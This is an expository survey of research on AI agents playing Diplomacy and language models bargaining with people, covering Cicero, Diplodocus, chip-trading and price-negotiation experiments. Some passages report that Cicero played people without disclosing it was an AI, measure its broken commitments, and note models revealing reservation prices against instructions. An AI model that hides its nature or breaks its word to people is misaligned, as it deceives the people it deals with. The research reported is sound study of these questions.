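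Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without showing it any human games. One neural network estimated how good a position was for each player, and another proposed promising orders. On each turn, the program looked for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders. It also tried small changes to those orders in case the network had missed better ones. An agent would learn to play well against itself from millions of such calculations, but whether it learns to play well with others depends on the game.

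The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version, France against Austria, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a balanced game of this type, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well as the opponent on average, whatever the opponent does, so an agent can ignore its opponent's customs. In 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged 87 per cent of the available points, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

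With seven players, an agent's result depended on which agents it played against. When one copy of SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games, joined six copies of DORA, it averaged 1.1 per cent. A single DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11.0 per cent, still below an equal share.

The difference comes from the need for allies. Suppose Russia has one army in Warsaw, and Germany and Austria each have an army next to it. Either neighbour can take Warsaw if the other supports the attack. If both attack, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody attacks. Each would rather take the city itself, but both may prefer a weaker Russia to a stalemate. This bargaining problem resembles the choice between two contracts, and without messages only a convention can settle it. Copies of DORA that have always let Germany attack will succeed together, but an agent from a group in which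 Austria attacks will fail among them, even if it calculates well.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA with the same method but a different random starting point, to test whether the first had done poorly among SearchBots simply because it was a weak player. One copy of the first DORA averaged 7.5 per cent among six of the second, and one copy of the second averaged 3.2 per cent among six of the first. If either had simply been stronger, it should have done well among copies of the other. Instead, the two runs appear to have produced different conventions, much as separate runs of LOLA had settled on different contracts.

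Another agent started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. It averaged 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs. Starting from human games had led it to conventions that suited SearchBot. No people took part in any of these seven-player tests, so they did not show how well DORA would do among human players.

### Learning conventions from examples

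An agent that will meet people could observe them to learn their conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich, in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), proposed combining self-play with examples of behaviour from the group that the agent will join. The examples only need to steer the agent towards the group's convention, because self-play can then teach it to play well within that convention.

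*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes the effect as enlarging the convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which self-play reaches it. The attack on Warsaw shows how this might work. Suppose the agents each earn 1 when their orders match and 0 otherwise, and each initially follows the "Germany attacks" convention with probability p. Following that convention earns p on average, and following the opposite one earns 1 − p. Self-play therefore leads to "Germany attacks" only if p starts above one half.

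Suppose that human games in which Germany attacks add 0.4 to the value of following that convention. Self-play will then lead to it whenever p + 0.4 is greater than 1 − p, or when p starts above 0.3. If every starting point is equally likely, this modest amount of evidence raises the chance of learning the human convention from 50 to 70 per cent.

*Adversarially Guided Self-Play* also argues that starting from a model trained on the examples can only improve an agent's chances of learning the right convention. In Diplomacy, this helped, but agents still drifted away from human play later. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an agent called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. According to Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and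 Planning*, self-play made DipNet stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. In their own tests, an agent that started from human games and then learned freely similarly drifted, becoming steadily worse at predicting human moves.

### A penalty for departing from human play

The remedy in the 2022 paper keeps a model of human play in the agent's objective throughout training. It builds on piKL, a method that Jacob and colleagues had introduced. Let π be the agent's policy, written as a probability for each possible action, and let τ be the policy of a model that imitates people. The agent chooses the π that maximises:

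u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) · ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

Here u(π) is the expected score, given what the other players do. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. λ sets the size of the penalty. If the agent's estimate u(a) of each action's value is fixed, the best policy makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ).

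Suppose the agent can support a neighbour or attack him. People support him 90 per cent of the time and attack him 10 per cent. The agent estimates a score of 0.20 for supporting and 0.30 for attacking. Its choice depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Chance of supporting | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

With a large λ, the agent copies people almost exactly, including their mistakes, while with a small λ it takes the higher score regardless of what people usually do. In between, it departs from human habits only as far as the gain justifies. With λ at 0.1, always attacking would bring an expected score of 0.30 minus a penalty of 0.23, leaving 0.07, compared with 0.21 for copying people exactly. If the expected gain were larger, the agent would attack more often at the same λ.

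An agent that must cooperate with people has to predict their play but need not imitate it. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used different values of λ for predicting players and for choosing the agent's own orders. During planning, their agent treated each player as one of several types, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. Types with a higher λ stayed closer to human habits, while those with a lower λ pursued the best score more freely. The agent then chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so it could look for a strong reply to roughly human play. On the first turn it used a larger λ, which made its openings more varied and more like those of people.

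The agent, Diplodocus, was trained in two versions, one of which stayed closer to human play. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to find the best reply to a model that imitates people. It had 62 human participants and 200 games, 50 for each agent. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
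|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the larger penalties | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of penalties | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 people and agents that played at least five games, and they adjust for the strength of the opponents and the power each player controlled. The average scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Still, DORA scored only slightly below an equal share, so it was a mediocre player among humans.

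Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. One noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. The expert thought DORA did not allow for vindictiveness, which can lead people to attack even when another move would be better for them. Another expert observed that DORA attacked too many players at once without accounting for them turning against it.

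BRBot's weakness, by contrast, was that it constantly used its orders to signal cooperation, sometimes to every other power. One expert pointed out that offering friendship to everyone conveys no more than offering it to no one, and may even look deceitful. All three experts most wanted to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent, although they disagreed about which one. One criticised Diplodocus-High for continuing to propose the same alliance after the other player had declined it.

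### Negotiating in English

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which plays the full game, including the messages between players. Its planner uses the same kind of penalty, but its model of human play also depends on the conversation. If a neighbour promises to withdraw, the model assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal. The planner also accounts for whether the neighbour would gain by breaking the promise.

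The planner chooses orders for Cicero and desired orders for the other player. A language model then writes a message to fit these plans. The researchers trained this model on about 12.9 million messages from more than 40,000 human games. Other programs discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plans or reveal too much.

This design avoids the drift that Lewis and colleagues encountered. Cicero's planner learned through self-play without exchanging messages, and its language model learned only from people, so no reward could shift its language away from English. Simulating conversations during self-play would also have taken a lot of computation. Bakhtin and colleagues relied instead on the fact that people's moves in the recorded games already reflected whatever they had agreed in their messages.

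In one example from the paper, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees and proposes that both withdraw, Cicero predicts with 85 per cent probability that England will withdraw, and pulls back too. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts with about 90 per cent probability that England will attack, and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees but asks France to give up two exposed positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but not its armies.

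In 2022, the researchers entered Cicero in an online league without telling its opponents that they were playing an AI agent. Over 40 games against 82 people, its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. No message sent during the games indicated that a player had recognised it as a program.

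### Negotiation or tactics

These results do not show how much the messages contributed. Diplodocus had scored about as well against people without sending any, although its opponents and game format were different. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate Cicero's negotiating from its tactics.

Researchers first ran 180 games of Diplomacy in which copies of Cicero controlled all seven powers, but only three copies could exchange messages. Depending on the game, those three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. Copies that sent only messages about moves did best, but they gained just 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, copies playing as France gained 2.8 more centres than those playing as Russia.

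Useful messages therefore made little difference when Cicero played with copies of itself. But the copies share a model of how a game should go, so they may need to talk less than strangers do. The experiment does not show that messages would have made as little difference with people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which two to four people played at each table and copies of Cicero filled the other places. This time, everybody knew that AI agents were taking part. A Cicero won 20 of the games. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power, although the advantage was small for some powers. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 and people 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

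To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their intended orders before each round of messages. For Cicero, they used the plans the program had already recorded. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted it without having already planned to. People and Cicero made suggestions in about the same share of their messages, around 8 per cent, but their success rates differed.

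| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People followed other people's suggestions about twice as often as Cicero's, and Cicero seldom followed anyone's. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its messages as more transactional than those of top human players, who use conversation to build alliances. Cicero's design may partly explain this. Its creators acknowledge that it considers messages only in relation to the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship later in the game.

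People also distrusted Cicero, although it kept its word more often than they did. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. The researchers' software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were genuine and the software missed promises that were not about particular moves, such as a promise of alliance.

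The players lied to Cicero more often than to each other. By their own account, they told 273 lies in about 5,150 messages to Cicero (roughly 5 per cent) and 45 in about 2,280 messages to people (roughly 2 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. Players could not be certain who was human, but their guesses improved during a game. Some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion may therefore have come from how people viewed AI agents rather than from what it wrote.

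On this evidence, Cicero's tactics probably account for most of its victories. It could win even when people knew it might be playing, believed it less and lied to it more. It remains uncertain how much its messages helped, because Wongkamjan and colleagues did not test people against a Cicero that could not send messages.

### Language models at the Diplomacy table

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and a large archive of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play Diplomacy and exchange messages with the other players. After a round of negotiation, the software prompts the model to summarise what the players have agreed and to state whether it intends to keep its side of the agreement. The model also rates its relationship with each other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

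The model chooses its orders using this summary, not the full conversation. This keeps the text short but can create a misunderstanding. If the summary records a tentative suggestion as a firm agreement, the model will choose its orders as though the other player had promised to cooperate, because it can no longer check the exact words.

Other recent work has studied how language models negotiate as well as whether they win. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the negotiation tactics in a large set of human games, and found strong correlations between some features of players' negotiation and their success. This is consistent with the finding that Cicero won mainly through tactical play, since people may depend on allies more than Cicero does. The better negotiators may also have been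 better at choosing moves, which could explain their success.

Li and colleagues also found that language models use different tactics from people, and showed that further training could make the models negotiate more like people. That might make their signals easier for a human partner to read, but it would not necessarily make them good negotiators. In the experiment with books, hats and balls, the agent that only imitated people reached the most deals with them, but it scored 4.7 points to their 5.8.

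## People and language models playing the same bargaining games

In Diplomacy, a player's skill at negotiating is hard to separate from their skill at moving armies. Qian and colleagues studied a simpler game in which players only trade. They had people, language models and a purpose-built program play it from identical starting positions, so the groups had the same gains available.

### Trading coloured chips

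The game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody. For each of the other colours, the computer assigns each player a private value at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players know this range but not each other's values.

The players take turns until each has made three proposals. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, one of them is picked at random to trade. Everybody can see how many chips the others hold and what they have proposed, but players cannot send messages. Each player earns the increase in the value of their chips.

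Suppose a seller values blue chips at $0.20 each, a buyer values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. Each blue chip the buyer gets from the seller creates a surplus of $0.70. If they exchange ten blue chips for ten green ones, the seller gives up $2 and receives $5, a gain of $3. The buyer gives up $5 and receives $9, a gain of $4. If the seller asked for only five green chips, the total gain would still be $7, but the seller would get $0.50 of it and the buyer $6.50.

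For each game, Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that any redistribution of the chips could produce without leaving any player worse off than at the start. This upper bound is based on all the players' private values, which no player knows in full.

The 216 people, recruited online, each played two games in groups of three and received $4 plus their gains from one of the games. Qian and colleagues then replayed the games with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o or entirely of Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models released in May 2024. The models' instructions closely followed those given to the people.

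The purpose-built programs were Bayesian agents, which keep a probability for every combination of chip values the other players might have. They assume players accept any trade that benefits them, and they propose the trade with the highest expected gain. For instance, if nobody accepts ten blue chips for ten green ones, the agent infers that neither other player values a blue chip above $0.50. The groups achieved the following shares of the upper bound.

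| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

With three colours, the difference between GPT-4o's 62 per cent and people's 59 per cent could be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse, so GPT-4o's result does not hold for language models in general. Prompting the models to draft several proposals and choose among them made little difference.

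### Similar totals from different offers

People and GPT-4o made very different proposals on the way to these similar totals. The averages below are for the three-colour game.

| Group | Proposer's gain, accepted proposals | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted proposals | Proposer's gain, rejected proposals | Chips offered per chip requested, rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | 1.04 | $1.83 | 0.84 |
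| GPT-4o | $0.44 | 1.77 | $0.35 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | 1.39 | $0.53 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | 0.94 | $3.39 | 0.78 |

People tended to exchange equal numbers of chips. Because the chips' values were private, an equal number was the only kind of equality that everyone could check, though it did not usually give both sides the same gain in money. Roth's $5 players had accepted 50 tickets in a similar position. When Qian and colleagues asked people about their strategies, 112 answers mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration, often in terms of fairness.

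GPT-4o gave away more, offering 1.6 chips for each one it requested in the median accepted proposal. At that ratio, the seller of blue chips might offer eight for five green ones, which would gain the seller $0.90 and the buyer $4.70. Exchanging eight for eight would instead gain the seller $2.40 and the buyer $3.20.

Qian and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o usually accepted each other's proposals, while people rejected each other's more often. The Bayesian agents' proposals frequently failed, but those that succeeded earned the proposer more than $3 on average. The researchers describe acceptance in words rather than percentages.

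GPT-4o agreed to trades easily, so it often committed its chips early and missed better trades. In one of the paper's examples, a player values blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10. The player accepts nine blue chips for nine red ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn, somebody offers ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2, but the player has only one red chip left. People more often passed up profitable trades that they could still have made.

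Some of the models' apparent generosity may have come from arithmetic errors. They proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did, even though their prompt included an instruction not to. The screen showed people what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade, whereas the models had to calculate this. Qian and colleagues suggest other causes, such as training on cooperative conversations, but acknowledge that the explanation remains unclear.

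Not every model gave chips away. About 90 per cent of the proposals from two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, exchanged one chip for one chip. These models rarely lost money on a proposal or gained much from one.

The experiment's most important limitation is that people never traded with models. Qian and colleagues predict that people will bargain harder when they recognise that a model concedes readily, and that dealing repeatedly with demanding agents could erode people's habit of making fair offers. Only live bargaining between people and models can test these predictions.

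### When bargainers make their concessions

Each side's moves towards a deal are easier to see when they haggle over one price than in the chip game, where players could agree on many separate trades. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models negotiating the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so the midpoint of the zone of possible agreement was $230,000.

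The human negotiations came from an experiment that Heddaya and colleagues published in 2023. For the models, Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, using the same model as buyer and seller. They then fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn x = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh produces an S-shaped curve, which suits a negotiator who holds firm, concedes and then holds firm again. Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the total concession, a controls how quickly the concession happens, and c controls when. Shah and colleagues derived two measures from the curve:

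Burstiness = a × b, after rescaling the sizes of a and b to lie between 0 and 1

Concession-Rigidity Index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T), where T is the number of turns

Burstiness measures the negotiator's fastest rate of concession. In the index, 1.32/|a| is the number of turns between the two sharpest bends in the curve, where most of the concession takes place. A negotiator who concedes within a short part of the conversation scores close to 1, and one who concedes steadily throughout scores close to 0.

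Human buyers scored 0.64 on the index in conversations that averaged 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns. GPT-4.1-mini buyers scored 0.008 over five turns, so they conceded throughout. Model buyers also scored lower on burstiness, at 0.18 to 0.29 compared with 0.39 for human buyers. Model sellers were much closer to human sellers on both measures. All these figures are rough, because a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any series of five or six offers.

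The prices show a clearer difference. The table gives medians, with each side's "anchor" as Shah and colleagues calculated it.

| Negotiators | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,500 | $229,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $225,000 | $227,500 | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $225,000 | $226,500 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $228,000 | $225,000 |
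| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $227,000 | $225,000 |

Shah and colleagues define the anchor both as the opening offer and as d, the middle of the curve. Only the second definition fits the human figures, because under the first, buyers would have opened above sellers. On this reading, people's offers centred close to the midpoint, and people also settled there. Model buyers' offers centred on the lowest price the seller could accept, and two of the four models typically settled there, which gave the buyer the entire $10,000 surplus. The results were similar when the negotiators could exchange only numbers.

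The buyers may have had help finding that price. Sellers run by three of the models often revealed their reservation price early, against instructions. Shah and colleagues also print the prompts for a follow-up experiment, in which they told buyers to aim for $225,000. If they used the same wording in the main experiment, its buyers were following instructions rather than misjudging what they could get.

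The follow-up experiment varied how urgently each side needed a deal and whether it had alternatives. These changes should move the price, but with GPT-4o-mini the median price stayed at $225,000 in all six versions that included details of the house. With GPT-4.1-nano, the median stayed between $233,800 and $235,000 in those versions, whether the seller's position was strong or weak.

People also asked more questions. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the tactics in each conversation and found that listening and probing made up 30 per cent of people's tactics but less than 5 per cent of any model's.

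### A buyer whose offers went down

In negotiations between people, the buyer's offers usually rise and the seller's usually fall, so each side can treat the other's latest offer as the worst deal it might still have to accept. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that broke this convention.

In one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini was buying a bicycle from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which opened at $450. The buyer offered $350, and the seller came down to $375. GPT-4o-mini then lowered its offer to $340, when a person would normally have accepted, held at $350 or offered a little more. The two still reached a deal, but Oh and colleagues think a human seller might have stopped negotiating. In a contrasting conversation about a bicycle, the buyer offered $350, the seller asked for $400, and the buyer went up to $375, which the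 seller accepted.

The model's private reasoning suggests that the lower offer was a mistake, though it looks like a tough tactic. Before making the offer, the model wrote that $375 was above its maximum budget, but according to the paper's list of products, a buyer could spend $400 on a bicycle. The seller could see the lower offer but not this reasoning.

Oh and colleagues report that smaller models often behave this way, though they do not say how often. They give another example in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), where a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, before returning to $480 and reaching a deal.

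When buying a camera, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $432 if the seller opened at $520 and $445 if the seller opened at $550, as one would expect if the opening price served as an anchor. It paid $423 when it made the first offer itself, but Gemini 1.5 Flash gained nothing by going first. Most of the models reached deals more often with models from the same family, possibly because they could interpret each other's offers more easily.

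### Inferring patience from the price

A negotiator's patience affects what an offer means, because someone who dislikes waiting may accept a worse price to finish sooner. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's patience from the prices it agreed to. They used a theory by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. The discount factor measures this patience, so a player with a factor of 0.9 values a deal in the next round at 90 per cent of the same deal now.

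Let the seller's discount factor be δₛ and the buyer's δᵦ. Suppose the seller claims a share x of the surplus when proposing, and the buyer claims y. The seller must leave the buyer as much as the buyer could get by waiting a round to propose, so x = 1 − δᵦy. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δₛx. Combining the two gives the share of a seller who moves first:

x = (1 − δᵦ) / (1 − δₛδᵦ)

If the players are equally patient, this becomes 1 / (1 + δ). Two very patient players divide the surplus almost equally, and the less patient they are, the larger the first proposer's share.

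Deng and colleagues had copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over an item that cost the seller $1,000, with both sides knowing the seller's cost and the buyer's value. When the copies were told to be patient, sellers got about 63 per cent of the surplus, which implies a discount factor of 0.59. When the copies were told that they were busy and wanted to close the deal quickly, the sellers' share rose to 78 per cent and the implied discount factor fell to 0.28. If the item was worth $2,000 to the buyer, these shares would mean prices of about $1,630 and $1,780.

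Even the "patient" copies therefore bargained as though each round of delay destroyed 41 per cent of a deal's value, although the prompt never specified any loss from delay. This estimate assumes that Rubinstein's theory explains the result, but a high opening price that acted as an anchor would also have raised the seller's share. Deng and colleagues did not compare the model with people, so the estimate does not show that the model was less patient than a human negotiator.

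Two of the paper's sample conversations show how much the model's behaviour could vary. In each, a copy of the same model played a buyer who would pay up to $1,100, and neither side knew the other's limit. Both times, the seller asked for $2,000 and then $1,500, turned down $1,000 and $1,050, and asked for $1,200. One buyer refused this price but kept negotiating, and bought the item for $1,100. The other left, much as the carpenter had given up on her customer.

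Newer models also differ from each other, so a person who learned what to expect from one could easily misread another. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 opened as a seller at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. As buyers, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 7.1 rounds on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 5.7 and captured only 24 per cent of the surplus.

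### What might mislead a human counterpart

None of these experiments put a person opposite a model, so what follows is inference. A falling offer seems the most likely to make both sides lose a deal. A human seller who is offered $340 after an offer of $350 may conclude that the buyer is negotiating in bad faith or has found a cheaper bicycle. Either belief could lead the seller to leave, even if it is false.

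An overly generous offer could mislead a person about how much chips are worth to the model. If a model offers eight blue chips for five green ones, a person can reasonably infer that a blue chip is worth no more than about $0.31 to it. If the model has miscalculated and a blue chip is worth $0.40 to it, it loses $0.70 on the trade. The person would then expect more blue chips at that low price, and might think the model had suddenly started bargaining harder when it later made a correctly calculated offer.

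A person might also disbelieve a model that tells the truth. A buyer used to sellers exaggerating may take "I can't go below $225,000" as a bluff and offer less. A model that holds to one price regardless of its bargaining position may also appear to have another offer. Models that ask few questions would be slow to discover either misunderstanding.

People's expectations of AI could add to the difficulty. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found that people made smaller opening offers to players labelled as AI, even though humans made all the decisions. A model as accommodating as GPT-4o might accept such an offer and get a poor deal for its principal, while one that refused to move from its target price might reach no deal.

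## People bargaining directly with an AI counterpart

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) compares people who bargained live with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with people who bargained with each other. The AI counterpart was real, whereas Godazgar and colleagues labelled some people as AI. Fu, Hanaki and Wang also tested whether people treat an AI agent better when its earnings may go to a person.

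### A game in which waiting is costly

Two players have up to three stages to divide 100 points. In stage 1, the first player offers the second some of the points. The second player can refuse and make a counteroffer in stage 2. The first player can refuse that and make a final offer in stage 3. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

As in Rubinstein's theory, each player has a discount factor. The first player's is 0.6 and the second player's is 0.4, so the second player loses more by waiting.

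| Stage | Who makes the offer | Value of each point to the first player | Value of each point to the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Second player | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | First player | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Suppose both players care only about their own points, and each knows this about the other. Working backwards from the last stage then gives a precise prediction. In stage 3, the second player gains nothing by refusing, so the first player can keep all 100 points, worth 36. In stage 2, the second player must match that by offering 60, because 60 × 0.6 = 36, and keeps the other 40, worth 16. In stage 1, the first player therefore needs to offer only 16 and can keep 84.

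Fu and colleagues took this game from an experiment that Ochs and Roth published in 1989. People in that experiment did not closely follow the prediction for selfish players, and their refusals and counteroffers suggested that they cared about fairness.

### Three kinds of counterpart

The new experiment took place at the University of Osaka in March 2026, after the researchers had registered their hypotheses. It had 78 participants, mostly undergraduates, in three groups of 26. Everyone played ten rounds and took a randomly chosen role in each. They received 500 yen for taking part, plus 40 yen for every point that counted towards their payment.

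In the first group, people played each other and changed partners every round. In the second, they played GPT-5.4 and read in the instructions that its points would not affect anybody's payment. People in the third group also played GPT-5.4, but its earnings could go to a person. A random draw decided whether a participant's payment depended on their own result in one round or on the result of an AI agent that had played the same role against somebody else.

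The model's prompt gave the rules, the discount factors and an instruction to earn as many points as possible, but no advice about tactics or fairness. Its input included what had happened earlier in the round but nothing from previous rounds. The prompt was the same in both AI groups, so the model had no information about whether its earnings might benefit a person. Participants knew which model they faced but did not see the prompt.

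| Result | Human counterpart | AI counterpart | AI with a possible beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers of exactly 50, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games settled in stage 1 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Games ending in an impasse | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average points of human first players | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
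| Average points of human second players | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

### Smaller offers to a machine

Hardly anybody followed the selfish prediction. Only one participant opened with an offer of 16, and only one opened lower. But after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and the round, people offered the AI 3.8 points less than they offered each other, a statistically significant difference.

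Fu and colleagues take this to mean that people care less about being fair to a machine. People may also have been looking for the most profitable offer. The researchers later sent GPT-5.4 each possible opening offer 100 times, using the same prompt. It accepted 30 per cent of offers at 24 points, 62 per cent at 30, 84 per cent at 34 and 98 per cent at 38. When it refused, it usually offered 60 points back, worth 36 to the first player.

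On those figures, a first player who offers 30 and accepts any counteroffer of 60 earns about 57 points on average. Offering 34 or 38 earns about 61, and offering 50 earns 50. The participants' average offer of 38 was therefore close to the best for someone who wanted only points. Opening offers fell by about one point per round, which would fit people learning how little they needed to give. But they fell at a similar rate against human counterparts, so learning does not explain the gap between the groups.

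The model was a poor example of a selfish player. It should have accepted any opening offer above 16, but it refused 41 of the 260 it received. In 40 of those cases, its counteroffer would have left it with less than it had just turned down. If it refuses 30 and offers 60 back, for instance, it keeps 40 points, which are worth only 16. Someone who assumed that a program told to maximise points would accept even a low offer might offer 20 and be refused, leaving both worse off.

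As first player, GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. When Fu and colleagues asked it in separate runs to explain its opening offers, it mostly cited the value lost through delay and rarely mentioned fairness. In one explanation, it calculated that the second player could get at most 16 by refusing, because 100 points in stage 3 would be worth 16. This leaves out stage 2, where each of the second player's points is worth 0.4. The correct calculation also gives 16, but only because of this game's discount factors. The model still offered 40, to make acceptance attractive.

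### Refusing an unequal offer

The researchers had expected people to refuse offers below 50 more often when they came from an AI. Over all ten rounds, people accepted such offers equally often from both kinds of counterpart. In the last five rounds, they were more willing to accept them from the AI.

People who had played the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had played each other, and fewer said they had retaliated against unfair offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that, with experience, participants came to see a low offer from a person as deliberate but blamed the AI less. Participants may also have worked out that refusing the AI's usual offer of 40 could not earn them more, because even a second player who kept all 100 points in stage 2 would get only 40 for them.

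People refused fewer of the AI's opening offers when its earnings could go to a person: three, compared with 18 in the other AI group. The same 26 people made all the decisions in each group, so the decisions were not independent, but the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for this. Agreements also came slightly earlier, after 1.10 stages on average instead of 1.22.

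When one person refused another's opening offer, 11 of 15 games ended in an impasse, leaving the pair with nothing. Only five of 38 such games did in the group whose AI had no beneficiary, and none of 24 in the other AI group. The AI's counteroffers probably helped, since they averaged 58 or 59 points, while people who refused another person's offer offered only 27 in return. Fu and colleagues add that the few human pairs who did not settle at once may simply have been harder to reconcile.

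These impasses also affect how to read the first player's advantage. The first player earned more than the second in every group, and human first players earned about five points more against an AI without a beneficiary than against a person. Leaving out the impasses, however, first players in human pairs also averaged about 56 points. Their share of the pair's combined earnings was still smaller, at 57.5 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent against an AI without a beneficiary and 61.5 per cent against an AI with a possible beneficiary.

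### What people expected of the AI

Before playing, participants predicted how people and the AI would bargain. They did not expect significantly different offers from the two, and both were less generous than participants in the AI groups had expected. Bargaining also ended sooner than all three groups had predicted. This error was larger among people facing an AI that had no beneficiary than among people facing each other.

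Participants who overestimated how much people would offer tended to make higher opening offers themselves and were less willing to accept offers below 50. Their predictions about the AI had no similarly clear effect. They seem to have judged the AI's offers by a standard of fairness they learned from dealing with people.

After the game, 24 of the 26 people in the beneficiary group said they had known that the AI's earnings could affect another participant's payment, but only 11 said this had influenced their decisions, two of them strongly. The two AI groups gave similar answers when asked whether the AI had intentions or emotions and whether it deserved fair treatment. The prospect of a beneficiary therefore probably changed what people thought a refusal would do rather than their view of the AI.

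### Telling people who benefits

In the group without a beneficiary, people who gave the AI less knew, correctly, that its points were worth nothing to anybody. They would be mistaken to treat an agent that has a principal the same way. Someone who refuses a worthwhile offer because it came from a machine loses money, and so does the principal. They might have accepted if they had known that a person was on the other side. A low offer that the agent accepts, by contrast, only changes how the two sides divide the surplus.

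Disclosing the beneficiary is an easy remedy, and in Osaka it reduced refusals but did not clearly increase offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the two decisions involve different considerations. By refusing, a second player takes money directly from the beneficiary, while a first player has a strong position to exploit and thinks mainly about what the other side will accept.

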